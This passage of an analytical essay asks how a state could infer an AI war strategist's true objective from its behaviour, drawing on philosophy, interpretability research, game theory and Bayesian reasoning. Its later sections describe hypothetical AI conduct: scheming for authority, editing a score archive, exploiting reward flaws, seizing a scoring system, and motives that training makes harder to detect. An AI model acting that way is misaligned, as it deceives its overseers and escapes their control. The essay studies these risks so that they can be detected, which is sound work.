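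Seeing the agent in more environments tightens the bounds. In the most favorable case, the agent learns which intervention is in force each time and responds with the best policy for it. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a guide for mathematicians, reports that an observer who knows the agent's utility can then recover exactly the causal structure and probabilities of everything that influences that utility. This is awkward for a state, which must already know the strategist's aim to learn the strategist's beliefs this way.

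### Beliefs about harm and fairness

A state may also want to know whether its strategist thinks its own decisions are harmful or unfair. Bellot and colleagues define harm and unfairness by comparison with what would have happened otherwise. The record is much more useful for inferring what the strategist thinks about harm than what it thinks about unfairness.

A decision harms someone if they would have been better off under a default decision. In the medical example, among patients without the drug, A works for 40% and B for 60%. If A is the default, the harm done by choosing B is the chance that a patient would have recovered on A but doesn't on B. The AI might believe that B cures everyone A would have cured, so the harm is zero. Or it might believe that B fails exactly those patients, so the harm is 40%, the most that is consistent with these cure rates.

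Judging fairness requires a different comparison, between a person's outcome and the outcome they would have had as a member of another group. Suppose a strategist's evacuation plan gets 70% of a border minority to safety. The strategist might believe that if the same people had belonged to the majority, all of them would have reached safety, or none, or any share in between. That share minus the actual 70% gives a gap anywhere from −0.7 to 0.3. Whatever the actual share, this range includes 0 and has a width of 1, so no record can show that the strategist considers its plan unfair, or that it considers the plan even roughly fair. Past decisions reveal the effects of choosing one plan over another, but not the effects of belonging to a different group, because no decision changed anyone's group.

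### Is there an objective to find?

So far we have assumed that the strategist has definite beliefs and aims, and that the observer's problem is to find out what they are. Interpretivist philosophers would question this. They hold that to have beliefs and aims is to behave in ways that an interpreter can make sense of by ascribing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Donald Davidson, David Lewis and Daniel Dennett as interpretivists.

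Davidson imagined an interpreter meeting a being with a wholly unfamiliar language. The interpreter has to work out what the being's words mean, what it believes and what it wants together, from what it does. Lewis asked how the physical facts about a person could settle what that person believes and wants. His answer relied on principles of charity, such as crediting people with roughly the beliefs and desires we would have had in their place. In Dennett's method, the intentional stance, we treat a system as rational, ascribe beliefs and desires to it and predict that it will act on them. If a woman boards up her windows and stocks up on food, it is reasonable to say that she believes a hurricane is coming. According to Dennett, having that belief is just a matter of her behavior fitting such a pattern. The pattern must be simpler than a list of what she did, which excludes utility functions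 like the one Shah made for a twitching robot.

Jerry Fodor defended the opposite view, that a belief or desire is a representation inside the system, something like a sentence in an inner language, which helps cause what the system does. The encyclopedia gives the example of an alien called Rudolfo, who steps out of a spacecraft and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. An interpretivist would say from his behavior alone that he has beliefs about tax deadlines. For Fodor, that would depend on whether he has the right representations in his head. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) requires both inner representations and stable dispositions to act, and examines whether a language model's outputs are stable enough for goals to be their best explanation.

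Davidson and Dennett both accept that two interpretations can be equally good with nothing to decide between them, but they disagree about how much this matters. Davidson compared the choice between them to the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius. Rescaled reward functions in inverse reinforcement learning differ in the same way.

In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett imagined two observers, Brown and Jones, who bet on what a woman named Ella will do. Their interpretations of her mostly agree, and both do well. When they bet differently, each wins some of the time. Brown once predicts that she will decide to kill herself, and Jones predicts that she won't. Even if Brown is right, Jones can attribute his mistake to noise, as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order steak or lobster. Dennett held that there may be no deeper fact about which interpretation describes her real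 beliefs.

### Looking inside

If Fodor is right, researchers might find a strategist's objective by examining its internals. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) looked for goals in a coding model, Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B. They gave it lists of two to four small programming tasks, such as checking whether any word in a list is a palindrome. They identified 122 attention heads whose combined output encodes the next task. Attention heads are components that carry information from earlier parts of a text to the current position. The researchers took this output three tokens (words or pieces of words) before the model began to write the next task, fed it to a separate run of the same model, and asked what operation was under way. The answer matched the upcoming task more than 90% of the time. Inserting the same output into a program in another language made the model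 carry out the task there in up to 96% of trials.

The model keeps rereading the list and comparing it with what it has already written, and it doesn't seem to hold on to this goal as it works. When Sen Sharma and colleagues changed what a larger set of 250 heads read from the list, the model switched to the substituted task about 94% of the time. They conclude that the model has a goal by Fodor's standard, but not if having a goal means maintaining a single inner state until the task is done.

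This is good evidence that a model can represent what it is about to do, but much weaker evidence that we could read a strategist's final objective, because the tasks came from the prompt and each was only a step. The equivalent for a strategist would be "take the bridgehead next", which all four strategists with identical records would represent. A few of the paper's examples are closer to the question. In one, a model that had learned to give risky financial advice also gave bad advice on other subjects. Just before it answered someone who was fed up with their husband, the readout described advice to take drastic action.

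Reading beliefs may be more immediately useful. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B navigate to a goal square on grids with walls. They trained a small classifier to reconstruct the model's picture of the grid from its internal activity. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. When it made those mistakes, the model seems to have still been trying to reach the goal, but with false beliefs about the grid.

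The figure needs some caution because two of the four possible moves on an open grid are often equally good, so some of the matches would happen by luck. Overall, the model's moves fit the reconstructed grid slightly worse than the real one (about 82% against 87%). Arghal and colleagues suggest this is because they reduced a blurred picture to single positions for the agent and the goal. They also found that simple edits to the model's internal activity didn't reliably change its moves, so they haven't shown that the picture guides those moves.

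Another of their tests shows the same trade-off between belief and aim. They put a key in a maze with no door to unlock. The agent picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves went toward the key. It may have wanted the key, or it may have believed that it would need one. The researchers conjecture that training had taught the model to associate keys with progress in games, an association that fits both explanations.

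### Measuring goal-directedness

Other researchers try to measure how strongly a system pursues a goal. In 2024, Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed that a system is goal-directed toward a utility function to the extent that we can predict its decisions by assuming it maximizes that function. On this measure, a mouse that wanders at random scores lowest for wanting cheese, and one that always takes the single best path to it scores highest. In 2025, Tom Everitt and colleagues added a correction for ability by first measuring what a model can do and then measuring how much of that ability it uses on a given task.

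Such a score is always relative to a proposed goal. The state-serving and victory-seeking reward functions make the same prediction for the twelve attacks in *campaign*, so the strategist would be equally goal-directed toward both.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One problem they raise is how finely to describe a goal. A mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just food, and most of its behavior won't show which. Likewise, a strategist may want victory, victory under its own command, or victory before the next election.

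Another problem arises when there is more than one agent. If two mice compete for the cheese and one moves away from it, that mouse may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell. Both the other mouse and the observer have to guess which. Working out the best move then requires a model of what each mouse believes about the other, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Such situations are common in war, so a measure that works for a mouse alone in a maze may be impossible to compute for a military strategist.

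Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a system can reveal its goal, because different systems can pursue the same goal through different mechanisms. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks and tested whether classifiers could identify each network's task from its weights. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is a fairly weak test because it used raw weights. Sen Sharma's group and Arghal's group instead examined a network's activity while it was running, and both found information about tasks and surroundings.

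A cruder way to measure goal-directedness is to count how often a model mentions the goal. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026) examined 946 plans that language models wrote while playing timed games of Risk, a board game of conquest. Gemini mentioned the final objective in 58.5% of its plans, compared with 3.1% for Claude, 1.4% for Kimi and 0.4% for GPT-5.1. Gemini mentioned it more often as it gained territory, and did so in every plan once it held 20 or more territories. Turns with plans that mentioned the objective gained an average of 5.2 territories, compared with 4.1 for other turns. But these figures are better evidence of how the models write plans than of their objectives, because a player that never mentions winning may want it just as much, and one that is already doing well has more reason to mention it.

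### Does the problem dissolve?

Rajcic and Søgaard think a measure of goal-directedness describes how well a modeling framework fits a system, not a property of the system itself. If they and Dennett are right, the question of which objective the strategist really has may have no answer. It may then seem that a government that can't find an answer isn't missing anything.

Sometimes there is no fact about which of several candidate objectives an agent has. Smith and colleagues give the example of someone who has left a keycard at home. We could say that they believe it is on the bed, in the bedroom or on some flat surface, and there may be no fact about which of these they believe. Likewise, if two descriptions of a strategist never lead to different decisions, there may be no fact about which is correct.

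"It serves the state" and "it seeks victories" predict different responses to a ceasefire offer. Interpretivists accept that there is a fact about whether the strategist will recommend accepting or refusing. They deny only that there must be a further fact about its real aim, behind everything it does and would do. Someone who had said that it serves the state could attribute a refusal to noise, as Jones does with Ella, and keep the interpretation, but the war would still continue.

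On Dennett's own account, the government has a reason to care about the choice, because which pattern we prefer may depend on how dangerous its errors are as well as how easy it is to use. Two interpretations may each be wrong about one decision in a hundred. If one is wrong about supply routes and the other about ceasefires, the government should prefer the first, because errors about ceasefires are more dangerous.

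More seriously, the strategist may behave inconsistently. If it is a language model, it might accept the ceasefire when a diplomat describes the terms and refuse when a general does. There would then be no single answer to what it would do, and perhaps no stable aim to ascribe to it. But the government could still test how often it refuses and under which descriptions. Rajcic and Søgaard recommend watching systems in realistic simulations instead of looking for goals inside them, although they accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful in practice.

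If the system represents its objectives internally, the government could also look for the objective before any offer arrives. It would still need to know the strategist's beliefs. Someone who found the weight of 8 inside the cautious strategist could not predict whether it would strike without also knowing its estimated chance of success.

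## What victories over opponents reveal about aims

A state can learn something about its strategist's beliefs from victories in all twelve campaigns, because a strategist with badly mistaken beliefs would probably have lost some of them. It can learn much less about the strategist's aims, because winning helps with almost anything a strategist might want.

### A means that many aims share

In 2008 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that capable AI systems with very different goals would all try to acquire resources. Researchers now call a means that serves many different ends a convergent instrumental goal. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) proves a version of Omohundro's claim in a simple model.

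The model universe consists of separate regions. The agent divides a pool of resources among the regions and acts in each one, and an action can use up resources or produce new ones. The agent assigns a value to each region's final state and carries out the plan with the highest total. It is indifferent to a region if it values every final state there equally.

Suppose a strategist is indifferent to a coastal province, and a campaign there would use only idle troops, return all of them and capture a port. The first theorem implies that at least one of the strategist's best plans takes resources from the province, because the strategist loses nothing by doing so. The second implies that every best plan does so if the port allows a better result elsewhere than the strategist could get without it. The third applies when the strategist cares about the province. If it could lose at most 3 units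 of value there, and the port improves its results elsewhere by more than 3, every best plan still takes resources from the province.

The proofs hold for any objective that the port would help achieve. The state-serving strategist would capture it, perhaps to end the war sooner, and so would the authority-seeking strategist, who might want to govern it.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares compare a powerful agent to a chess program that plays far better than its human opponent. The human can't predict the program's next move but can be almost certain that it will win. Such a victory doesn't help an observer infer the agent's aims, because it was almost certain under every candidate objective. Skill may even make the moves less informative. According to the article *Instrumental convergence*, two very strong chess engines are more likely to solve a problem in the same way than two weak ones, whose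 quirks lead them to different solutions.

The model has limits, most of them acknowledged in the paper. The agent always finds the best plan, which no real planner can do. Regions affect one another only through the agent's resources. The model can include other agents only if the agent already has some way to predict what its actions will lead to in their regions, so it is of little use for studying an enemy who is trying to outguess the agent.

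Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to the usual inference from such results. He argues that although power might help agents with many different goals, it doesn't follow that they will pursue it, let alone far enough to disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare.

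This is a good reason not to assume that the authority-seeking strategist would stage a coup. But it doesn't make the twelve victories any more informative, because the state ordered those campaigns and the strategist didn't have to give up anything it valued to win them. When winning involves losses, such as civilian lives, strategists with different aims may accept different losses, and what a strategist accepts can reveal more about its aims than the victory does.

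Choices between different kinds of advantage can also reveal aims. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, considers agents whose utility functions are drawn at random, without favoring any outcome in advance. He measures power by the range of outcomes, and of gambles over outcomes, that an agent can bring about. If one option allows everything another does and more, a random agent is more likely to choose it. But in many pairs, neither option allows everything the other does, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power can predict which of them random agents will tend to choose.

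We can recast the two options in his proof as treaties. Suppose a war can end in victory, settlement, stalemate or defeat. The first treaty lets the strategist rule out any one of these endings and leaves the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one ending to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. A strategist that minds only defeat prefers the first treaty because it can rule defeat out, whereas the second would leave a 1/6 chance of it. A strategist that wants only victory prefers the second, which gives it a 1/2 chance of victory instead of 1/3. Both strategists want power, but we can distinguish their aims by which treaty they choose.

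Tarsney thinks convergence predicts behavior best when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which almost any agent would want. It predicts less in a world of many rivals, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other things.

### Wins in Bayes's rule

Bayes's rule gives the effect of a piece of evidence $E$ on the odds that the strategist has the right objective, meaning the state's own, instead of a wrong one:

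$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid E)}{P(\text{wrong} \mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(E \mid \text{right})}{P(E \mid \text{wrong})}$$

Suppose officials start with odds of 4 to 1 that a strategist's objective is right, which is a probability of 80%. If strategists with right and wrong objectives are equally likely to win, the likelihood ratio is 1, so winning doesn't change the odds. They are still 4 to 1 after twelve wins, or after any other number.

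Now the enemy offers a settlement that gives the state what it wanted. A strategist with the right objective would accept with probability 0.9, and one with a wrong objective with probability 0.3. If the strategist accepts, the odds that the objective is right rise from 4:1 to 12:1, or about 92%. These probabilities are invented, but only their ratio, which is 3, affects the odds. Any number of decisions with a ratio of 1 would leave the odds unchanged.

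Wins can even count against a strategist. One that shares the state's aims may sometimes forgo a victory, for example by lifting a siege because the people in the city are starving. Say that it wins 90% of its contests, while a strategist with a wrong objective, which never holds back, wins 98%. Each win then multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.98, or about 0.92. Ten straight wins give

$$4 \times \left(\frac{0.9}{0.98}\right)^{10} \approx 1.7$$

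so the odds fall from 4 to 1 to about 1.7 to 1. After seventeen straight wins, a wrong objective is the more likely explanation.

With the same numbers, a contest that doesn't end in a win multiplies the odds by 5 (0.1/0.02). Nine wins and one failure to win would leave the odds at about 9 to 1, much better than the odds after ten wins. This is only true if both kinds of strategist are equally skilled. Otherwise the officials would have to work out whether the strategist spared the city or failed to take it.

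They should also be careful about counting the same kind of evidence twice. The 0.3 is an average over all the wrong objectives. Suppose the strategist would accept a settlement 60% of the time under half of them (weighted by probability) and never under the other half. The first acceptance eliminates the second group and brings the odds to 12 to 1. A second acceptance then has a ratio of only 0.9/0.6, so it raises the odds to 18 to 1. Multiplying by 3 again would incorrectly give 36 to 1.

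Victories do rule some things out. A strategist that wins only half its contests would win ten in a row about once in a thousand tries. If officials began with even odds between that strategist and one that wins 95% of the time, ten wins would move the odds to about 600 to 1 in favor of the better one. The wins also make it unlikely that the strategist is indifferent to winning or wants to lose, because such a strategist would have had little reason to do what winning requires. (It could still win by some fixed habit, as with the indifferent strategist that always takes the first option on its list.)

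The wins rule out less if the opponent was weak. If even a poor strategist would have won 90% of the time, the same ten wins would move even odds only to about 1.7 to 1.

So a long run of wins over strong opponents is excellent evidence that the strategist is competent and that winning serves its aims, but both are true of all four strategists, so the wins don't help us tell them apart.

### Loose moves in Go

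The details of a win can reveal an aim that the result alone does not. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one. DeepMind had trained it to win, and a win by half a point counted as much as a win by thirty. When AlphaGo was ahead, it often made endgame moves that gave away points. In 2017 it won its first game against Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, by half a point, the smallest possible margin.

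These loose moves looked like mistakes to observers who assumed that a strong player takes every point it can. According to DeepMind, AlphaGo maximized its chance of winning, regardless of the margin. Suppose one move wins 99% of the time by about 2 points, and another wins 97% of the time by about 12. The first is better for a player who only wants to win, and the second for one who wants points. Once observers knew the objective, they could read a loose move as a sign that the program estimated it was very likely to win.

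The moves alone didn't show whether the program gave away points because of its aims or because it lacked skill. A program trained to maximize points but weak at endgames could have given them away too. Observers could settle the question because DeepMind knew what it had trained the program to do.

KataGo, a program that David Wu released in 2019, gives some weight to the score as well as to winning, partly to discourage loose moves. A win-loss record wouldn't distinguish this objective from that of winning alone. While a game is close, the two objectives favor mostly the same moves, since gaining points is then the way to win. They favor different moves when one side is clearly ahead or behind. In its fourth game against Lee, AlphaGo fell behind after he made a brilliant move, and it then played a series of moves that commentators found bizarre. A player who cares about the margin would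 try to keep the loss small, but one who cares only about winning loses nothing by trying a move that works only if the opponent blunders.

The same should be true in war. In a desperate, evenly matched battle, the state-serving and victory-seeking strategists would fight in much the same way, so the victories people admire most may reveal the least about aims. When victory is nearly certain, the victory-seeking strategist might sacrifice another thousand lives to raise its chance of winning from 97% to 99%. When defeat is nearly certain, it might risk the whole army for a 2% chance of winning, while the state-serving strategist would ask for surrender terms.

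### What an equilibrium leaves open

A strategist's behavior also depends on what its opponents and allies do, so an observer sees only the preferences that those other players happen to bring out. Game theorists often describe settled behavior as a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only its own strategy. Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, examine which payoffs are compatible with an observed equilibrium.

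In the main example, two hunters can work together to catch a stag or go after hares separately. The observer sees both hunting the stag. This shows that neither hunter would gain by switching to hares while the other stays with the stag, but it doesn't show a hunter's payoffs when the other goes after hares. The table gives one hunter's payoffs in a typical version of the game, along with other payoffs that fit the observation equally well.

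| What the two hunters do | Actual payoff | Payoff that also fits |
|---|---|---|
| Both hunt the stag | 3 | 2 |
| This hunter goes after hares, the other hunts the stag | 0 | 0 |
| This hunter hunts the stag, the other goes after hares | 0 | 0 |
| Both go after hares | 1 | −1 |

If a hunter's partner deserts the stag, the hunter should also switch to hares under the actual payoffs, for a payoff of 1 instead of 0. Under the other payoffs, the hunter should keep hunting the stag alone, for a payoff of 0 instead of −1. Similarly, if two allied armies have always attacked together, their joint victories don't show whether one would keep attacking after the other went home.

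Freihaut and Ramponi contrast games with the single-agent case, where all optimal policies for a given reward function are equally good. A game can have several equilibria with very different payoffs. An observer who has seen only one equilibrium may infer payoffs that create equilibria the real game lacks or eliminate ones it has.

Noise helps the observer here, as it does with a single agent. If both players choose noisily and the observer knows how noisy they are, the observer can infer from their choices how much better one action is than another on average, weighted by how often the opponent takes each of its own actions. In a symmetric stag hunt between two players with different noise levels, the observer can work out the gain from staying with the stag when the partner does and the gain from switching to hares when the partner does, but not the four individual payoffs.

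Freihaut and Ramponi can infer more about rewards by assuming that each reward is a sum of two parts, one depending only on the player's own action and one only on the opponent's. In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the part that depends on the player's own action can then be identified up to a constant. This assumption would rarely be reasonable in war. It implies, for example, that sending reinforcements to a town is worth the same whether or not the enemy attacks it.

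Another approach is to accept the ambiguity and estimate the whole set of payoffs that fit the observed play. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (Barbara, Poiani and colleagues, 2026) determines how many observations this takes when two players keep playing the same equilibrium. As with a single agent, the set always includes zero payoffs for every outcome.

If the players are in an exact equilibrium, inferring their payoffs from their behavior can be impossible. Suppose one general never retreats and another retreats once in a million battles. For the first, standing firm must be at least as good as retreating, and it could be far better. The second does both, so in equilibrium both options must be equally good for that general. An observer couldn't tell the generals apart after any realistic number of battles, even though very different sets of payoffs fit their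 behavior.

Barbara and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that every action a player ever takes has at least some minimum probability. The observer must first watch long enough to see all of these actions. If the minimum is 1%, the observer needs about 300 battles for a 95% chance of seeing a particular action that rare. Once the observer has seen every action, the number of further observations needed is inversely proportional to the square of the permitted error. The problem is also solvable if the players are only approximately in equilibrium, meaning that neither could gain more than a small amount $\alpha$ by switching strategies. But the number of observations needed is then also inversely proportional to $\alpha$, so it grows without limit as the players approach an exact equilibrium.

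Even a perfect estimate of the payoffs compatible with joint stag hunting would still include both columns of the table.

### Two objectives and one opponent

Unlimited data may also fail to show how a strategist would respond to a new opponent. Suppose a strategist must decide whether to reinforce a sector of the front or hold its troops in reserve, without knowing whether the enemy is attacking there or only feinting. A strategist that aims to stop attacks wants troops there if the attack is real, while one that aims to fill the front wants them there whatever the enemy does.

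| Choice | Against an attack | Against a feint | Average against an even mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack-stopping strategist reinforces | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Front-filling strategist reinforces | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Either strategist keeps a reserve | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose an enemy attacks half the time and feints half the time. Reinforcing is then worth 2 on average to both the front-filling strategist and the attack-stopping strategist, and holding a reserve is worth 1. If they choose noisily, with the noise parameter at 1, each reinforces about 73% of the time, so watching even a million such decisions wouldn't help us tell them apart. If the enemy switches to constant feints, the front-filling strategist still reinforces about 73% of the time, but the attack-stopping strategist does so only about 27% of the time.

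Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) prove in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* that this kind of ambiguity can be harmful. In their setting, a leader commits to a policy, which can be a mix of actions, and a follower responds sensibly but with some randomness. The leader wants to learn the follower's rewards in order to choose a better policy. Here the strategist is the follower, and the leader could be an enemy or an officer playing the enemy in an exercise.

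For any single policy that the leader might use, Bergerault and colleagues construct two followers who both respond by choosing each of two actions half the time. If the leader changes its policy in one direction, one follower chooses the first action more often and the other chooses it less often. Changing the policy in the opposite direction reverses these effects. The leader wants the follower to take the first action, but it can't work out which way to move using only data from the original policy.

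With an even mix as the original policy and the same level of noise, moving all the way in the right direction gets the wanted response about 62% of the time, and moving in the wrong direction gets it about 38% of the time. Keeping the original policy gets it 50% of the time, which is safer but about 12 percentage points short of the best result. Bergerault and colleagues prove that no method restricted to the original policy can guarantee a result within a certain fixed distance of the best with probability above one-half, however much data it has.

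The leader can do better by changing its policy and watching how the follower responds. Their algorithm keeps an estimate of the follower's rewards and in each round chooses the policy whose response should most reduce the remaining uncertainty. After $K$ interactions, the leader's loss from not knowing the true rewards shrinks in proportion to $K^{-1/2}$, apart from logarithmic factors. Cutting the loss to a tenth therefore takes about a hundred times as many interactions. They also prove that no method can achieve a faster rate in the hardest games.

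The guarantee requires an initial exploration stage, which can be very long if the follower has so little noise that it almost never takes its less preferred actions. The theory also assumes that the follower's reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the leader knows how noisy the follower is.

Bergerault and colleagues tested the algorithm in a simulation of Lobéké National Park in Cameroon, based on recorded elephant movements. Rangers choose among 23 patrol schedules, and poachers respond by choosing among 23 locations, preferring those with more to poach and fewer patrols. Over 50 runs, the algorithm roughly matched or beat every alternative. Some of the alternatives used observations of poachers responding to rangers who were already playing an equilibrium strategy, which in practice would require solving the game beforehand.

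On the task the rangers had during training, the best of these passive methods did nearly as well as the algorithm. The algorithm's advantage was larger when the researchers gave the rangers new priorities and used the inferred rewards to plan new patrols. We would expect this if watching one fixed policy reveals enough to keep playing the same game but not to play a different one. The simulated poachers followed exactly the behavioral model that the algorithm assumed, so real poachers would probably be harder to learn about.

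In an artificial game, the researchers made only one of the leader's actions informative. Their algorithm found it quickly, while methods that chose policies at random did worse as the number of uninformative actions grew. A state that has only ever sent its strategist into battle is in a similar position if it wants to know whether the strategist would accept peace. But a strategist may be harder to probe than the followers in this game, because the followers respond only to the current policy, while a strategist might notice the test and respond to that.

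### Reading the intentions of states

Scholars of international relations similarly disagree about whether one state can infer another's intentions from its conduct. A large army is useful for both conquest and defense, so it is weak evidence of either intention, much as victories are weak evidence of a strategist's aims.

In *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (2015), the political scientist Sebastian Rosato argued that great powers can't be confident that their rivals' intentions are benign. Intentions exist in leaders' minds, where other states can't observe them. Outward signs such as a state's ideology, form of government or arms policy are compatible with both peaceful and aggressive intentions. Even if a state reads a rival's intentions correctly, the rival's leaders could later change their minds or be replaced.

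Charles Glaser, Andrew Kydd, Mark Haas and John Owen replied in the journal *International Security*. Glaser and Kydd have long argued that a state can reveal something about its motives through costly signals, actions that a state with hostile aims would lose too much by imitating. Kydd's main example is the end of the Cold War. In 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty eliminating a class of nuclear missiles, and in 1988 he announced that the Soviet Union would cut its army by half a million troops without asking for anything in return. In Kydd's view, these concessions reassured Western governments because a Soviet Union planning to expand would have been unlikely to make them.

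To see how a costly signal works, suppose a state can destroy the bridging equipment its army would need for an invasion. A peaceful state would lose 1 unit of value by doing this, and an aggressive state would lose 10. If its neighbors' trust is worth 5 units to either kind of state, only a peaceful state will destroy the equipment, so destroying it proves that the state is peaceful. But if trust is worth 15 units to an aggressive state, perhaps because its neighbors would then disarm, it will destroy the equipment too, and the neighbors can't tell from this which kind of state it is.

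Skeptics can use the same reasoning against the historical example. The Soviet economy was failing, so even a hostile government might have decided it could no longer afford such a large army. The cuts would then have been a smaller sacrifice than they looked, and weaker evidence of good intentions.

Much of the disagreement is about how much confidence a state needs. Rosato is surely right that conduct rarely makes intentions certain. But a state can act sensibly without certainty, and Bayes's rule does not require it. At odds of 12 to 1, there is a 1 in 13 chance that the strategist has a wrong objective. That risk may be too high to give it control of nuclear weapons, but low enough to let it draft ceasefire terms that ministers will read before signing.

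Rosato's argument is more persuasive about the size of the ratios. Accepting a settlement is good evidence only because a strategist with a wrong objective would have to give up something it wants. The authority-seeking strategist loses its wartime powers when the war ends. But if it expects the government to reward its restraint with command of all the armed forces, accepting may be its best move too. Suppose this expectation raises its chance of accepting from 0.3 to 0.85. Acceptance would then move the odds from 4 to 1 to only about 4.2 to 1, instead of 12 to 1.

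## What training for victory says about the objective

The officials who started with odds of 4 to 1 needed a basis for that figure. If their own state built the strategist, they may say they don't need to infer its aim from its behavior, because they know what they trained it to do. This is reasonable, and the same reasoning explained AlphaGo's loose moves.

AlphaGo only chose moves on a board, so whether it aimed to win or to get whatever its training had rewarded made no difference to which moves it played. An AI strategist that advises a government will eventually face a choice that depends on which aim it has, and officials may not be able to predict what it will do from what they know about its training.

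### What a training score acts on

Suppose the state trains its strategist on a million simulated campaigns. The simulator gives 1 point for a victory and 0 for anything else, and no simulated enemy ever offers terms. After each campaign, reinforcement learning adjusts the numbers inside the strategist's neural network, called weights, so that choices that led to a high score become more likely. In the simplest version, the change after action $a$ in situation $s$ is

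$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, G\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights, $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability the network gave the action, and $G$ is the discounted sum of the rewards that followed. The gradient $\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction in which to change the weights to make the action more likely, and $\eta$ sets the step size.

The score affects the weights only through $G$, which depends on what the strategist did and what happened next. The four strategists would plan the same simulated campaigns, win equally often and earn the same $G$. The scores therefore don't favor any of the four over the others, however long training lasts.

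The rest of the formula depends on the network's internals. Making an attack more likely usually means strengthening the computation that led to it, which is a desire for victory in the victory-seeking strategist and a desire for authority in the authority-seeking one. Training therefore tends to strengthen whichever motive is already producing the wins, while the score logs look the same for both strategists.

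If two motives lead to different behavior during training, the scores favor one of them, but it may be the wrong one. Suppose the state-serving strategist gives up victory to spare one besieged city in twenty and wins every other time. It averages 0.95 points while the victory-seeking strategist averages 1, so training on this simulator pushes a strategist away from the state's aims.

### Motives that fit the training equally well

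*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) turns this kind of reasoning into a general method. It starts with cognitive patterns, which are computations inside an AI system that influence its actions. A pattern is selected when it gains influence, and reinforcement learning selects patterns by the results of the actions they promote. A motivation is a pattern that promotes whatever actions are predicted to bring about a particular result.

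They then draw a causal graph, with arrows from causes to effects. Their example is a coding agent, but we can draw the same graph for a strategist. Its choices affect whether it wins simulated campaigns and whether a panel of officers likes its plans. The wins and the officers' marks determine its score. The score determines whether the motive behind those choices still has influence in the version the state uses in real wars. That influence then leads to further effects, such as real victories, budgets and authority. To assess a motive, we find its aim on the graph and ask whether pursuing that aim also leads to the motive being selected.

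Whether training favors an objective can depend on what the strategist is able to do. Suppose the strategist wants a high number in the archive that stores old scores. If it can edit the archive, it does that, which doesn't improve its real score, so training doesn't favor this objective. If it can't edit the archive, its best option is to win campaigns, so training favors the objective.

Mallen and Shlegeris identify three families of motives that do as well as possible in training.

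| Family | Aim | Example of a strategist | Its advice on a real ceasefire offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seekers | Reward, or selection itself | Wants a high score, or wants the state to keep using it | Whatever it expects to earn a good score or keep it in use |
| Schemers | Something that selection makes possible | Wants lasting authority, and can get it only if the state puts it into service | Refuse, unless accepting would bring more authority later |
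| Kludges | A patchwork of narrower aims that together score well | Wants to capture headquarters, protect supply lines and please the officers | Hard to predict, since no offer ever came up in training |

The consultation-seeking strategist belongs to the first family, and the authority-seeking strategist belongs to the second. The victory-seeking strategist resembles the third, except that it has a single aim instead of a patchwork of aims. The state-serving strategist does equally well only if the score measures exactly what the state wants.

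That doesn't rule it out, because training rarely reaches the best possible score. Mallen and Shlegeris think many current models finish training without trying some tricks that would have earned more reward. Developers can also help by correcting the score or by changing their instructions to match it. If a bug in the simulator counts a city as captured once a scout enters it, developers can tell the strategist to treat a scout's entry as capture for this exercise. Exploiting the bug then counts as following orders, so it no longer gives an advantage to motives that ignore orders.

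Developers also select models by testing them. In an "honest test", the ministry truthfully offers the strategist control of its own score in an isolated exercise. A strategist that wants only a high score now should accept, even if it expects the ministry to withdraw it from service afterward, though it might refuse if it doesn't believe the offer. One that wants to stay in service should decline. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) warns that training models to pass such tests can replace a motive that is easy to notice with one that isn't.

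Suppose the ministry has ten candidate strategists. Six share the state's aims, three want a high score, and one wants to stay in service. If the ministry discards the three that want a high score because they take the bait, the share with the right aims rises from 60% to 86%, so the test was worth running. If it instead retrains those three until they decline the bait, all ten will pass. In the worst case, four of the ten will want above all to stay in service, and this test can't detect them.

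The danger from a score-seeking strategist also depends on how much of its work it thinks is scored together. If it expects a separate score for each day's plan, it has little time to benefit from seizing control of anything, but if it thinks the whole war gets one score, taking over the scoring system might be its best plan.

### Clarifications and criticisms

In May 2026 Mallen explained further why motives matter even when they all produce the same behavior in training. Models often get reward by exploiting flaws in how developers measure success, and people who notice this don't always ask what motivates it. A more capable model that wanted reward could find new ways to get it, while a model with a patchwork of habits tuned to its training would be unlikely to carry out an unprecedented plan competently. Mallen compared this to human evolution, which selected for curiosity, status-seeking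 and a taste for risk. People who differ in these traits lead very different lives today.

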